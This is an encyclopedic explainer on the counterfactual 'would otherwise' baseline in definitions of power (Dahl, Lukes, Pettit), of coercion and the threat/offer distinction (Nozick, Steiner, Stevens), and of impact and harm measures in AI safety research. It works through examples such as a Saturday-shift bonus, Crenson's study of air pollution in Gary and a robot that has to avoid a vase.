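# The "would otherwise" baseline in definitions of power, coercion and AI impact

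## What does "would otherwise" stand for in definitions of power, coercion and impact?

A baseline is the actual or hypothetical situation with which someone compares an outcome or a proposal. Several concepts in political science, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) research need a baseline because they concern the difference one party makes to another. The political scientist Dahl held in *The Concept of Power* that one party, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can lead B to do things that B "would not otherwise do". Many philosophers hold that coercion works through threats, and that someone who makes a threat, unlike someone who makes an offer, proposes to leave the recipient worse off than they would otherwise be. Some AI researchers penalise a system for its impact, meaning the distance between the current state of the world and a reference state, often the one the world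 would otherwise be in.

A claim about power concerns what B does, a claim about coercion concerns how well off B is, and a claim about impact concerns the state of the world at large. Each compares the actual situation with an alternative, so anyone who applies one of these definitions must first specify the alternative.

### Counterfactuals and what they leave unsaid

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Its supposition alone rarely determines its consequence. A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) is "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman made into a puzzle in 1947. The sentence is true only if there was oxygen, the match was dry and there wasn't much wind, but the speaker mentions none of these conditions. The speaker also can't hold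 fixed every fact except the striking, because one of those facts is that the match did not light.

Many philosophers deal with this by considering only the closest possible worlds, the courses of events that differ from the actual one as little as the supposition allows. Which differences count can depend on what is being discussed. Willard Van Orman Quine imagined Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. People discussing Caesar's brutality will accept that he would have used the atom bomb, while people discussing his choice of weapons may prefer to say he would have used catapults.

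A definition that contains "would otherwise" leaves more unspecified than the match sentence does, because it doesn't even state the supposition. "Otherwise" abbreviates "if not", and the reader has to supply the rest: if not for this act, this person, or this breach of a promise. Until someone supplies it, two people can accept the same definition, agree on everything that actually happened, and still disagree about whether the definition applies.

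A medical example shows how much the meaning of "would otherwise" can matter. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm of an action by how much better off the person would have been had the agent taken a chosen "default action" instead. Suppose a disease kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. A second cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive again. With no treatment as the default, the first treatment harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of all patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without it.

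A doctor who withholds the first treatment causes no harm if the default is no treatment, because she has done the same as the default. If the default is instead the first treatment, the same figures imply that withholding it harms three patients in ten, the ones who die untreated but would have lived with it. Richens and colleagues accept that the default should vary with the question. They suggest a placebo for measuring the harm a medicine does, and standard clinical policy for measuring the harm of a negligent decision.

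In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm by comparing a person's outcome with a "default utility", a number for how well off the person is at the baseline. They consider it a merit of the definition that people can disagree about this number. In one example, a hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family points out that a human reader would probably have saved the patient. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy available, and that the fair comparison is with the outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

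### The Saturday shift

Suppose an employer tells a worker in December that he must come in on Saturday or lose this year's bonus. The worker earns £30,000 a year for a Monday-to-Friday job, and in each of the past five Decembers the employer has paid him a £500 bonus without requiring weekend work. His written contract describes the bonus as discretionary. The best job he could have had elsewhere pays £28,000.

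The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out a way to classify such proposals. The employer has in effect said that the worker gets the bonus if he comes in and does not get it if he stays at home. The test compares the outcome the worker likes less, staying at home without the bonus, with the baseline. The proposal is a threat if that outcome leaves him worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it does not.

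| Baseline | Income at the baseline | Income if he stays at home | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's practice | £30,500 | £30,000 | £500 worse | Threat |
| What the contract promises | £30,000 | £30,000 | None | Offer |
| A world without this employer | £28,000 | £30,000 | £2,000 better | Offer |

Last year's practice gives a predictive baseline, which is what would in fact have happened, judged by past practice or the best forecast. The two usually agree, but not always. Suppose sales collapsed in the autumn and the finance director had already decided to scrap the bonus. Five years of payments would still suggest £500, but anyone who knew of the decision would forecast nothing. If the forecast is the baseline, the Saturday shift is a chance to earn back a bonus that had already been scrapped, so the proposal is an offer rather than a threat.

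The contract supplies a moralized baseline, which is what ought to have happened or what the person had a right to. Whether the proposal is a threat then depends on the contract's wording. If the contract had guaranteed the bonus on criteria that did not include Saturdays, the proposal would be a threat to withhold £500 that the employer owed. Even when a bonus is discretionary, the British workplace guidance in Acas' *Entitlement to a bonus* says that the employer must decide fairly whether to pay it, and that a worker may be able to claim breach of contract if the employer does not. So the worker may have a right to a fair decision but not to the £500, and it is not obvious what figure to put in the table for that right.

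An employee may also acquire a right to a bonus through what Acas calls "custom and practice", if the employer has regularly paid it without any written agreement. According to Acas' *Custom and practice*, this cannot happen where it would contradict a written term. The first two rows of the table therefore differ because of the word "discretionary". Without it, five years of payments might have raised the second row to match the first.

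The same split appears outside employment. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses a donor who has given money to a college for years and now says he will stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give, and Zimmerman supposes that justice favours admitting the women, but he still calls the proposal a coercive threat. The college stands to lose relative to the donor's past gifts, but not relative to what the donor owes it.

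The world without this employer is a baseline that depends on the labour market, and it can give odd results. If the outside salary rises to £31,000, staying at home on Saturday leaves the worker £1,000 below the baseline, which makes the proposal a threat. But coming in also leaves him £500 below it, even without counting the lost weekend. Half of the £1,000 shortfall therefore remains whatever he does on Saturday, because the comparison covers the whole job rather than the one demand.

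Zimmerman considers a narrower alternative, what the recipient could have done for himself without the other party's proposal. He uses it to challenge baselines drawn from past practice, under which a shopkeeper's price rise would be a coercive threat. He argues that if the customer can buy more cheaply elsewhere, the new price is merely unattractive.

We can't tell from these sums whether the employer exercised power in Dahl's sense, because that depends on where the worker would have spent Saturday without the message. If he had already planned to come in and finish an order, the message did not change his conduct, whatever the table shows about the proposal.

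### Four choices in one phrase

Each row of the table reflects several decisions about "otherwise": what to remove from the actual situation, when the alternative history begins, how other people behave in it, and whether the baseline is what would happen or what should happen.

An omission baseline removes only the influencing party's act, while an absence baseline removes the party altogether. Without the Saturday message, the worker still draws his salary, but without the employer he doesn't. An omission baseline also has to specify what the employer does instead, and "nothing" is not always a sufficient answer. An employer who does nothing pays the £500 bonus if the payroll software issues it unless a manager stops it, but not if a manager has to approve it each December.

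The starting moment matters because small differences grow. If the alternative history begins on the morning of the message, the worker is a five-year employee with a free weekend. If it begins on the day he took the job, he may by now have a different trade in a different town. We must also decide how much of the past to change to make the supposition believable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thrill-seeking but not suicidal friend sitting on the edge of a roof with no net below. We can say "If she jumped, she would fall to her death" if we hold everything fixed up to the jump. We can also say "If she had jumped, she would have made sure there was a net" if we go further back and consider what would have led such a person to jump. Philosophers call this second kind of reasoning backtracking, and it is easy to do in the Saturday case. If we hold the past fixed, an employer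 who sends no message pays the bonus as usual, but if we backtrack, perhaps this employer would have stayed silent only if there had been no rush order, in which case the year might have been too poor for a bonus.

If one agent had been absent, other people would have acted differently too. If this employer had never existed, a rival might have opened in the same street and hired the same man on the same terms. The same problem arises in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, where Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the world containing an AI with a world in which nobody ever successfully turned it on. They concede in a footnote that people who found that the AI had failed to start would probably just try again, so a realistic forecast of the world without the AI may still include it, slightly delayed.

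Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to choose between two neighbouring camps, one of refugees and one of rebels about to massacre them. It bombs the refugees by mistake. If it hadn't, the rebels would have killed the same people, so the refugees are no worse off on a plain comparison of outcomes. Most people would still say that the drone harmed them. Beckers and colleagues use an account of causation that lets an analyst hold certain actual facts fixed, here that the rebels never attacked. With that fact fixed, the refugees would have survived if the drone had not bombed them, so the bombing counts as the cause of their deaths.

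Finally, "would otherwise" can refer to what would in fact happen or to what should happen. If an employer has underpaid overtime every month for years, we would predict the low rate this month, even though the law requires the full one. The philosopher Robert Nozick described the baseline for threats as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each of those adjectives has both a predictive and a moral sense. For example, we can expect a habitual latecomer to be late, in the predictive sense, while still expecting him to be on time, in the moral sense. Choosing a norm can make some of the other choices unnecessary. If the baseline is what a contract guarantees, nobody needs to guess how rival firms would have behaved. But it also requires choosing among many moral standards, just as forecasting requires choosing among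 many methods.

### The same choices for an AI agent

AI researchers have to make these decisions precise enough to write into a program. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that acts in a series of time steps. At each step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of its environment, and responds with an *action*. It also receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to select actions, which may involve chance. A *no-op*, short for "no operation", is an action by which the agent does nothing for one step, with the same effect as switching it off for that step.

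Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room containing a vase. The state includes the positions of the robot, the box and the vase. A step to the left is an action, a policy might take the robot around the vase, and the robot receives a reward when the box reaches the far side. To define what would otherwise have happened, a designer specifies a policy for the robot to follow in the alternative history and the step at which that history begins. The robot might perform no-ops (actions that do nothing) from the first step, or a single no-op in place of its latest action. Both alternatives differ from a room with no robot, because a robot that performs no-ops in a doorway still blocks it.

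People affected by an action may not compare it with doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. An alert would give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to respond, but the collision is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured both drivers much more severely, so Bob is better off by that comparison. But Bob compares his injury with what would have happened if the car had alerted him. He says he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again unhurt. Assessing his complaint requires predicting what he would have done in those eight seconds.

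## When someone has power over another, what is the comparison, and how is it known?

Dahl introduced his 1957 definition of power with two examples of someone giving orders to drivers. In the first, a man on a street corner commands every driver to keep to the right, and every driver does. Hardly anyone would say he has power over them, because they were already keeping right. In the second, a policeman tells drivers to turn at a junction where most go straight ahead, and they turn. He has power over them because they do something they would not otherwise have done.

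Dahl measures the amount of power by subtracting one probability from another. Let w be an act by A and x a response by B. Then A's power over B, for that act and that response, is

M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w),

the probability that B does x if A does w, minus the probability that B does x if A does not. His student Jones has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays if his teacher does nothing, and 99 in a hundred if the teacher threatens to fail him, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A polite request would leave the chance at 0.01, so the teacher has no power over Jones's reading by that means. M can also be negative. If a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the request always sends the boy off swimming when he would otherwise have stayed in, then M for staying at home is −1.

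The second term of the formula is the baseline, which in Jones's case is "no action on my part", with everything else that bears on his reading unchanged. This is an omission baseline because the teacher still runs the course and could still fail him.

However, P(x | not w) can be read as how often B does x when A does not act, while the definition concerns what B would have done on this occasion. These can differ when A picks the occasions. In Dahl's example, the Senate votes for higher taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for them on television and 0.1 if he does not. A president who saved his appeals for votes he was already likely to win could produce the same figures without changing any senator's vote. Dahl chose to avoid the question of whether power is a kind of cause, so the formula alone does not rule out this case.

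### Without the act, or without the person

In *Dahl's power and republican freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2008) builds on the classic analysis but corrects it. He also extends it beyond single acts with single effects, so that it can cover domination, a standing capacity to control someone. Two of his corrections concern the word "otherwise".

One problem is that A can exercise power over B even though B would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose Jones had already packed the book and meant to read it on the train. The threat now makes almost no difference to whether he reads it, so M is close to zero. But he can no longer put the book down at a dull chapter without failing the course. We could fix the measure by changing the response to whether Jones carries on once he is bored, and the teacher has a great deal of power over that. But to measure that power, we would have to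 know what Jones would have done in a situation that may never arise.

A similar difficulty arises when two parties act on B at the same time and either act alone would have been enough. The sociologist Steven Lukes discusses this case in *Power* (2005, first published in 1974). Suppose two managers each order a clerk to stay late. If we remove either order, he still stays because of the other, so neither manager makes a difference to the result. If we remove both, he goes home. Lukes says that both managers exercise power in an "operative" sense, and keeps the "effective" sense for someone who does make the difference. To detect operative power, we have to leave out of the baseline both A's act and any other act that would have been enough.

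Pettit's other correction is that "without A's act" differs from "without A". The choice between these baselines can matter a great deal. Suppose an intrusive father wants his daughter to practise the violin this evening. If he is away, the chance that she practises is 0.6 (the figures here are invented). If he is at home and says nothing, it is 0.3, because he tends to listen at the door and comment afterwards, and she would rather not play than have him hear. If he is at home and apologises for the habit, it is 0.5.

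On the omission baseline, the apology gives the father 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 of power over her practising. On the absence baseline he has 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is negative power. The two figures differ by the effect of his being in the house at all:

0.5 − 0.6 = (0.5 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.6), or −0.1 = 0.2 − 0.3.

Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. The omission baseline is the one to use when advising the father on whether to apologise, and the absence baseline shows whether having him around harms the daughter's music. His apology, however sincere, makes up for only two thirds of the harm. The father can also choose to be absent by going out for the evening. This is the most effective way for him to make her practise, since it raises the chance by 0.3 compared with sitting at home in silence.

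Viminitz (2016) draws a similar distinction for bargaining, between two parties who never meet and two who meet but fail to agree. A buyer who drives two hours to look at a car and then cannot agree on a price has lost an afternoon he would have kept if he had never seen the advertisement. The car's owner can profit from this, because by the time they haggle, the buyer is comparing buying the car with going home without it.

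### Power and luck

People often get what they want without doing anything, and the political theorist Brian Barry used the omission baseline to separate this from power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his definitions. An actor's luck is the probability that they get what they want without trying, and their decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability. If the response in the formula for M is defined as whatever the actor wants, luck is the formula's second term and decisiveness is M itself.

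Suppose two building firms need planning permission from a town council, again with invented figures. The first gets permission 90% of the time without lobbying and 95% with it, so its luck is 0.9 and its decisiveness is 0.05. The second gets permission 20% of the time without lobbying and 60% with it, so its luck is 0.2 and its decisiveness is 0.4. The first firm would rank far ahead on successes but behind on the difference that lobbying makes.

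Barry, too, distinguishes power from decisiveness. For him, an actor has more power the more opposition they can overcome, so we must consider how they would fare if other people's preferences were less favourable. Suppose an election brings in councillors who dislike building. The first firm now gets permission 10% of the time if it does nothing and 80% if it lobbies, while the second gets it 5% of the time whether or not it lobbies. The first firm was more powerful all along, although this made almost no difference while the council agreed with it. Barry's test therefore needs a range of baselines, one for each way that other people's preferences might be distributed.

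The same reasoning applies to states. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Barry would call Mexico luckier, but not more powerful for that reason.

The political scientist Keith Dowding extended the idea in a way that Barry disputed. He argued that some groups, including capitalists, are "systematically lucky": because of the way society is arranged, they get what they want without acting. Governments that face elections risk losing them if they damage the economy, so business owners often don't need to intervene. Dowding warned against inferring that if some people are powerless, somebody else must be stopping them. As a test, he proposed that a group is powerful if it can respond when someone challenges its interests, and merely lucky if it cannot.

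Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their business, since a government's prospects at the next election depend on what they do. This is partly a disagreement about baselines. The "without trying" baseline leaves the firms in place, employing people and deciding where to invest, so it already includes the influence of that activity, which is then counted as luck. The absence baseline would reveal this influence, but a country with no firms at all is too remote for us to learn much from the comparison. Lukes and Haglund instead compare capitalist countries with one another, and point out that those with a social democratic history, such as the Scandinavian countries, differ from the rest in income distribution and welfare provision. They conclude that political choices determine how much power capitalists have, so "luck" is a misleading word for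 it.

Lukes and Haglund have another objection, which applies to both Barry's test and Dowding's. To find out how much opposition someone could overcome, an analyst varies other people's preferences and holds that person's resources fixed. But powerful people can use their resources to shape what others want, for instance through the news media, and to make it harder or riskier to act on it. Lukes and Haglund point to American employers, who face only mild penalties for breaking the law on unions and can usually outlast workers in a long dispute. Workers who never try to form a union may appear not to want one. If the employer is the reason they don't try, its power has prevented opposition, but an analyst who takes the workers' apparent preferences as given will count the lack of opposition as the employer's good luck.

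### The senator who does nothing

All these comparisons need a figure for something that did not happen. Dahl faced this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their power over Senate votes on foreign policy and on taxes. The senators had all held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, and the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac* listed every vote. A senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. His power when he works for a bill is the chance that it passes with his efforts minus the chance that it passes if he does nothing. His power when he works against it is the chance that it passes if he does nothing minus the chance that it passes despite his efforts.

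But nobody had kept a systematic record of what senators did before a vote, so the researchers had to treat the votes themselves as evidence of it. A vote is for or against, which left them with no cases of a senator doing nothing. Dahl notes that the gap closes if we add the two kinds of power together, because the missing figure cancels:

(p_for − p_nothing) + (p_nothing − p_against) = p_for − p_against.

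The sum is easy to calculate, but it no longer includes the case where the senator does nothing. Bills might pass 80% of the time when one senator supports them and 50% of the time when he opposes them or stays out of it. For another senator, the figure might be 80% when he supports a bill or stays out of it, and 50% when he opposes it. Both score 0.3, although the first can only raise a bill's chances and the second can only lower them.

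A worse problem is the senator Dahl calls a chameleon, who takes no position beforehand, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. If he always guesses right, every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails, so he gets the highest possible score even though the Senate has power over him and he has none over the Senate. A satellite causes the same problem by following a single colleague. Dahl imagines Senator Hoey always following Senator George, whom nearly every seasoned observer thought the most powerful man in the chamber. Hoey would then rank as high as George without influencing anybody, though Dahl had no evidence that Hoey did this. A researcher who had watched the senators before the vote could set such cases aside because the senator did nothing to influence the vote, but hardly anyone had made such observations for past sessions.

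Dahl's article ends with an imagined argument between a theoretician and an "operationalist", who thinks a concept is worth no more than the procedure for measuring it. The operationalist would give up the general concept because researchers can seldom make the observations the definition requires. The theoretician answers that researchers can at least use the definition to see what is wrong with their substitute measures. The chameleon example supports the theoretician, because we can call the chameleon's perfect score an error only if we know what the score was meant to estimate.

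*Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015), which defends Dahl against inaccurate criticism, says that this distinction between an abstract concept and the working definitions used in particular studies is fundamental for him. It also points out that his concept implies nothing about B's preferences.

### Clean air in Gary and East Chicago

B's preferences are nevertheless very useful evidence when A and B openly disagree. If A prevails, we can usually assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. Lukes says that conflict supplies the counterfactual "ready-made". He thinks this is one reason why so many political scientists insisted, wrongly in his view, that power requires visible conflict. When nobody objects, an analyst who alleges power needs other grounds for what Lukes calls the "relevant counterfactual", the claim that B would have thought or acted differently but for A. The analyst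 also has to identify how A prevented it.

His main example is *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), in which Matthew Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make an issue of their dirty air. Crenson compared two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and similar in population. East Chicago acted on air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and, at the time, no strong party organisation, whereas Gary had a strong party organisation and was dominated by a single company, US Steel, which had built the town.

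US Steel did very little. Crenson argued that its reputation was enough, because people in Gary anticipated how it might react and did not raise the issue of air pollution. When campaigners did raise it, company executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then take no position. One campaigner later wished there had been a fight, because then "something might have been accomplished".

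The omission baseline works badly here. US Steel mostly did nothing, so what would have happened had it done nothing is roughly what did happen. On Barry's definitions, the company was lucky, because it got what it wanted without trying. Lukes avoids this result by allowing a failure to act to count as an exercise of power, provided the act would have had consequences we can specify. We then have to choose which act to use for the comparison. US Steel might have supported an ordinance or fought one in public, and if the campaigner was right, even open hostility would have brought cleaner air sooner.

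Lukes limits the choice of comparison. For him, to say that someone exercised power is to hold them at least partly responsible for the result, so they must have been able to act differently and to find out what their conduct would lead to. A drug company that markets a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its scientists did not know of the danger, because they could have checked. Cigarette makers did not exercise that power before anyone suspected smoking was harmful. This is a reason to prefer omission to absence as the baseline when assigning responsibility, since a company can be responsible for keeping quiet about a danger but hardly for the fact that it exists.

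In Crenson's comparison, however, East Chicago is closer to a Gary that no single company dominated than to one in which US Steel had spoken up. It is an imperfect substitute because the two cities also differed in their party organisations. Crenson therefore also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. The pollution issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power, and a strong party organisation generally held it back too. This makes it less likely that Gary was a peculiar case, although a pattern across cities cannot show what any one of them would have done in other circumstances.

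A rival explanation, which doesn't depend on anyone's reputation, predicts some delay in any town. As Crenson observed, industry bears the cost of pollution control, while the benefit is spread thinly over the whole public. Industry will therefore resist strongly and the public will support the measure weakly. Dowding's warning was about this kind of case. But East Chicago faced the same obstacle and acted thirteen years earlier than Gary, so the obstacle cannot explain the difference between the two towns.

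### Who decides what people would have wanted?

The political scientist Nelson Polsby had objected to this style of research before Crenson's book appeared. For every event there are infinitely many others that might have happened, so somebody has to select the ones that matter. Polsby was content to study outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get. He thought it quite unsatisfactory for outsiders to select outcomes the residents had shown no interest in, because this was likely to prejudice the findings. Raymond Wolfinger added that if a researcher has a theory of how people with certain interests behave when left to themselves, and the people in some town don't behave that way, then either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

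The objection is especially strong against Lukes, who counts an effect on people as power only if it goes against their interests, and who allows that they may not recognise those interests. An analyst who believes that workers have a real interest in socialism can then take workers' support for socialism as the baseline, and infer that power is at work wherever they vote for non-socialists.

Lukes answers that it may be hard to show that someone exercised power in a silent town, but that this does not justify his opponents' conclusion that nobody did. A researcher who sees no conflict and concludes that everyone genuinely agrees has also assumed something about what people would otherwise think. Lukes and Haglund go further and hold that every conception of power, including those that social scientists present as purely analytical, depends on some moral and political viewpoint.

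That last reply does little to settle a particular case. If every baseline reflects somebody's values, the analyst's baseline is no better or worse than its rivals. It seems more useful to separate the choice of which absent event to study from the judgment of whether it would have happened. Values may well decide the first, and nobody needs a neutral reason for studying clean air, but they should not decide the second. Gary is an easy case because, as Lukes acknowledges, hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned, it is very plausible that they would choose clean air if they had the choice and the information, and similar people nearby did choose it.

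Even so, he makes the second claim only on the assumption that cleaner air would not have led to job losses. That is a large assumption in a town that depended on one employer. Some residents may have kept quiet because they weighed the smoke against their wages. Whether their silence reflects the company's power or their own judgement depends on whether we also remove the town's dependence on the company from the baseline.

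In other cases the evidence is thinner. Lukes suggests watching what people do when those in power lose some of their control. He borrows one example from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci: the Catholic Church suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution cut it off from the faithful. He adds the reaction of the Czechs when the authorities relaxed their control in 1968. These examples compare the same people before and after, so they don't require a twin city. But when one power is removed, another often replaces it. The revolutionaries who broke the Church's hold on France had considerable power themselves, so what French people did under them is weak evidence of what they would have done if left alone.

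He also suggests looking at how people respond to chances of escape in ordinary times. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes in India frequently adopted the customs and rites of Brahmins to rise, though in theory this was forbidden, which suggests they had not simply accepted the caste system. A sceptic could say that trying to rise within the system is a way of accepting it. Lukes finds the behaviour of the Untouchables, the group at the very bottom, more telling. At various times they converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, religions that proclaimed equality. He admits that such evidence will never be conclusive, but the conversions partly answer Wolfinger, since someone who thought the lower castes were content would not have predicted them.

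### Asking B

*What B would otherwise do* (2006), a critique in the journal *Organization*, argues that researchers who study power inside companies and other organisations often don't establish what B would otherwise have done, even though their theories start from Dahl's definition and so depend on knowing it. It argues that they rely instead on untested assumptions that reflect their own ideologies, and it sorts these assumptions into six kinds. This criticism is broader than Polsby's because it covers the major conceptions of power in the field, not only those that appeal to hidden interests.

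Its remedy is to treat the question as empirical and take an "emic" approach, which in anthropology means describing people's conduct in their own terms. The researcher would try to learn from the people concerned what they would otherwise do, rather than derive it from a theory of what workers or managers are like. This must be right for many everyday cases. The worker in the Saturday case knows what he had planned to do that day, so anyone who wants to know whether the message changed his conduct should begin by asking him.

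His answer is less reliable the further back the alternative history begins. If he has spent five years in a firm where everyone comes in when the manager asks, he may sincerely say that he would have come in anyway. He could be right about this Saturday and still have little idea what he would think of weekend work had he spent those years somewhere else. To find that out, a researcher would do better to follow Crenson and look for workers like him at a firm where nobody asks.

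## What makes a proposal a threat rather than an offer?

The teacher who threatened to fail Jones had a great deal of power over whether he read the book. A teacher who promised him £500 for reading it might have had just as much, because Dahl's measure depends only on how much an act changes what Jones is likely to do. But most philosophers would say the threat coerced him and the promise did not, so an account of coercion has to distinguish them.

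Much of the modern discussion starts from Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, one person coerces another into not doing something if and only if six conditions hold:

1. The coercer wants to stop the recipient from choosing the action.
2. The coercer tells the recipient something.
3. What the coercer says implies that if the recipient does the action, the coercer will do something that makes it less attractive to the recipient than not doing it.
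4. The recipient finds this credible.
5. The recipient does not do the action.
6. The recipient holds back at least partly to make the announced consequence less likely.

In the Saturday case, the action is staying at home. The employer meets conditions 1 to 3 by sending the message, and the remaining conditions are met if the worker believes it and comes in partly to save his bonus. If he stays at home anyway, the employer has tried to coerce him and failed. Having the worker carried to the office would not be coercion in Nozick's sense either, because it would not work through the worker's choice.

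These conditions do not yet separate threats from offers, because a promise of £500 for reading the book also makes not reading it less attractive than reading it. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university course handout, sets out Nozick's fuller list, which therefore requires that the consequence be a threatened one and that the recipient would be worse off for defying the threat. He added the last requirement to handle the case of a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word. You now have no reason to go on talking, but you would lose nothing by trying, so he has not coerced you into silence.

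Nozick also had to distinguish threats from warnings. Suppose a factory owner announces that he will close if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open, and commits himself to closing only to influence the vote, he is threatening them. If he would close after such a vote anyway, and says so only to inform them, he is warning them. The closure is then already part of the baseline, so the announcement doesn't make the workers worse off. The handout lists as disputed a third case, in which he would close anyway but announces it because he hopes to change the result.

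### Two conditionals and a comparison

A threat and an offer can have the same logical form. In both, the proposer states what they will do if the recipient complies and what they will do if the recipient refuses. "Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a drug company could put the same proposal to a patient who needs its medicine.

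The test used for the Saturday shift also works on this pair of conditionals. The recipient's action determines which one applies, and the proposal can influence her only if she prefers one of the proposer's two possible responses to the other. We take the conditional with the response she likes less and, as before, ask whether she would be worse off under it than at the baseline.

A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. She would rather be left alone, so we compare what he will do if she keeps them with what would normally happen. Normally she could keep them and come to no harm, so the proposal is a threat. A salesman tells a customer that he will provide a holiday if she pays and will not if she does not. She would rather have the holiday, so we look at what happens if she does not pay. She gets no holiday,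 which is also what would normally happen, so the proposal is an offer.

We need to compare the proposer's responses, not the branches as wholes. In *Coercive Offers*, Stevens (1988) imagines someone who proposes to give a woman a handful of beans for her cow, which she would much rather keep. If we picked the branch she likes less overall, we would pick the trade, find that it leaves her worse off than usual, and call a silly offer a threat. But the proposer's two responses are giving her beans and not giving her beans, and she doesn't object to receiving beans. The relevant branch is therefore the one without beans, in which she still has her cow.

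Some proposals combine a reward with a penalty: "I'll give you $10 if you do it and kill you if you don't." The philosopher Hillel Steiner called these *throffers*. Let a be how desirable compliance is to the recipient given the proposal, b how desirable refusal is, and n how desirable the course of events would have been without any proposal. Steiner's definitions were:

- offer: a > b = n
- threat: n > a > b
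- throffer: a > n > b

The proposal to trade beans for the cow doesn't fit Steiner's definitions. If keeping the cow is worth 100 and the beans are worth 1 (invented figures), then refusing (b) and the baseline (n) are both worth 100 and accepting (a) is worth 1, which matches none of the three patterns. If the proposer adds that he will kill the woman unless she accepts the beans, b becomes an enormous negative number, while n and a stay the same. Steiner's definitions make this a plain threat, although it includes a small reward for complying.

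Stevens traces the problem to using a single figure, n, as the comparison for two different actions. He replaces it with two figures: c is how desirable the demanded action would have been without the proposal, and d is how desirable not doing it would have been. An offer raises the value of complying and doesn't change the value of refusing, so a > c and b = d. A threat lowers the value of refusing and doesn't change the value of complying, so a = c and b < d. A throffer raises the value of complying and lowers the value of refusing. Giving away a cow for nothing is worth 0, so the beans raise the value of parting with her from 0 to 1. The proposal is therefore an offer, though no sensible owner would accept it.

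Stevens treats throffers as a separate kind of proposal, while the two-conditional test classes them as threats because the penalty for refusing would leave the recipient worse off than normal. The choice of label matters little, since the proposal includes the penalty under either classification.

A threat can also be too weak to coerce anyone. Zimmerman suggests that coercion requires the gap between complying and refusing, a − b in Steiner's notation, to reach some threshold. The highwayman's proposal clearly reaches it, but "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" does not, because most people would rather retie their shoes than hand over their money. Zimmerman is unsure about a man who threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer unless he is given $199, and doubts that anyone can place the threshold precisely. The gap measures how much pressure the recipient is under, but it includes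 no baseline, so it cannot distinguish a threat from a very attractive offer.

### The slave and the addict

Nozick's baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events", works well when people usually act as they ought to. For example, people do not usually hurt passers-by who keep their valuables, and they ought not to. When people usually act otherwise, the results can be strange. Suppose a man finds a stranger drowning and demands payment before he will pull her out. If people in the area routinely rescue swimmers, he is threatening to withhold what she would normally get, but if they routinely let swimmers drown, he is making her an offer, so his proposal looks better because his neighbours are callous.

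In Nozick's best-known case, a slave-owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave now performs a task that is unpleasant, but less so than a beating. On the predictive baseline this is an offer, since a slave who refuses will get the beating he would have got anyway. But a slave who does the task to escape a beating has surely been coerced. The moralized baseline makes the proposal a threat, because the owner ought not to beat him at all.

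The addict's case supports the opposite conclusion. A supplier who has regularly sold an addict drugs for $20 announces that he will now supply them only if the addict beats up a certain person. On the predictive baseline this is a threat, because an addict who refuses loses drugs he could otherwise have expected to buy. Nozick thought the supplier was also making an offer of drugs in return for the beating. If we suppose that the supplier ought not to sell drugs at all, the addict gets no drugs on the moralized baseline, so refusing leaves him no worse off and the proposal is not a threat.

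Nozick contrasts this case with one in which the police arrest the usual supplier and, that same morning, a stranger who had nothing to do with the arrest makes the same proposal. Without the stranger, the addict would have no drugs that day, so the proposal is an offer on either baseline. In both cases the addict must choose between beating someone up for drugs and going without, and only his prospects before the proposal differ.

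When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the course of events "that the recipient of the action prefers", as quoted in Maximilian Kiener's entry on coercion in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The slave would prefer the morally required course, in which nobody beats him, and the addict would presumably prefer the usual one, in which he gets his dose for $20. Both proposals therefore count as threats, as Nozick wanted.

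The recipient will always prefer the better of the two courses, so in effect the rule sets the baseline at whichever is higher. Let r be how well off the recipient is after refusing, p how well off at the predictive baseline and m how well off at the moralized one. The proposal is a threat when

r < max(p, m).

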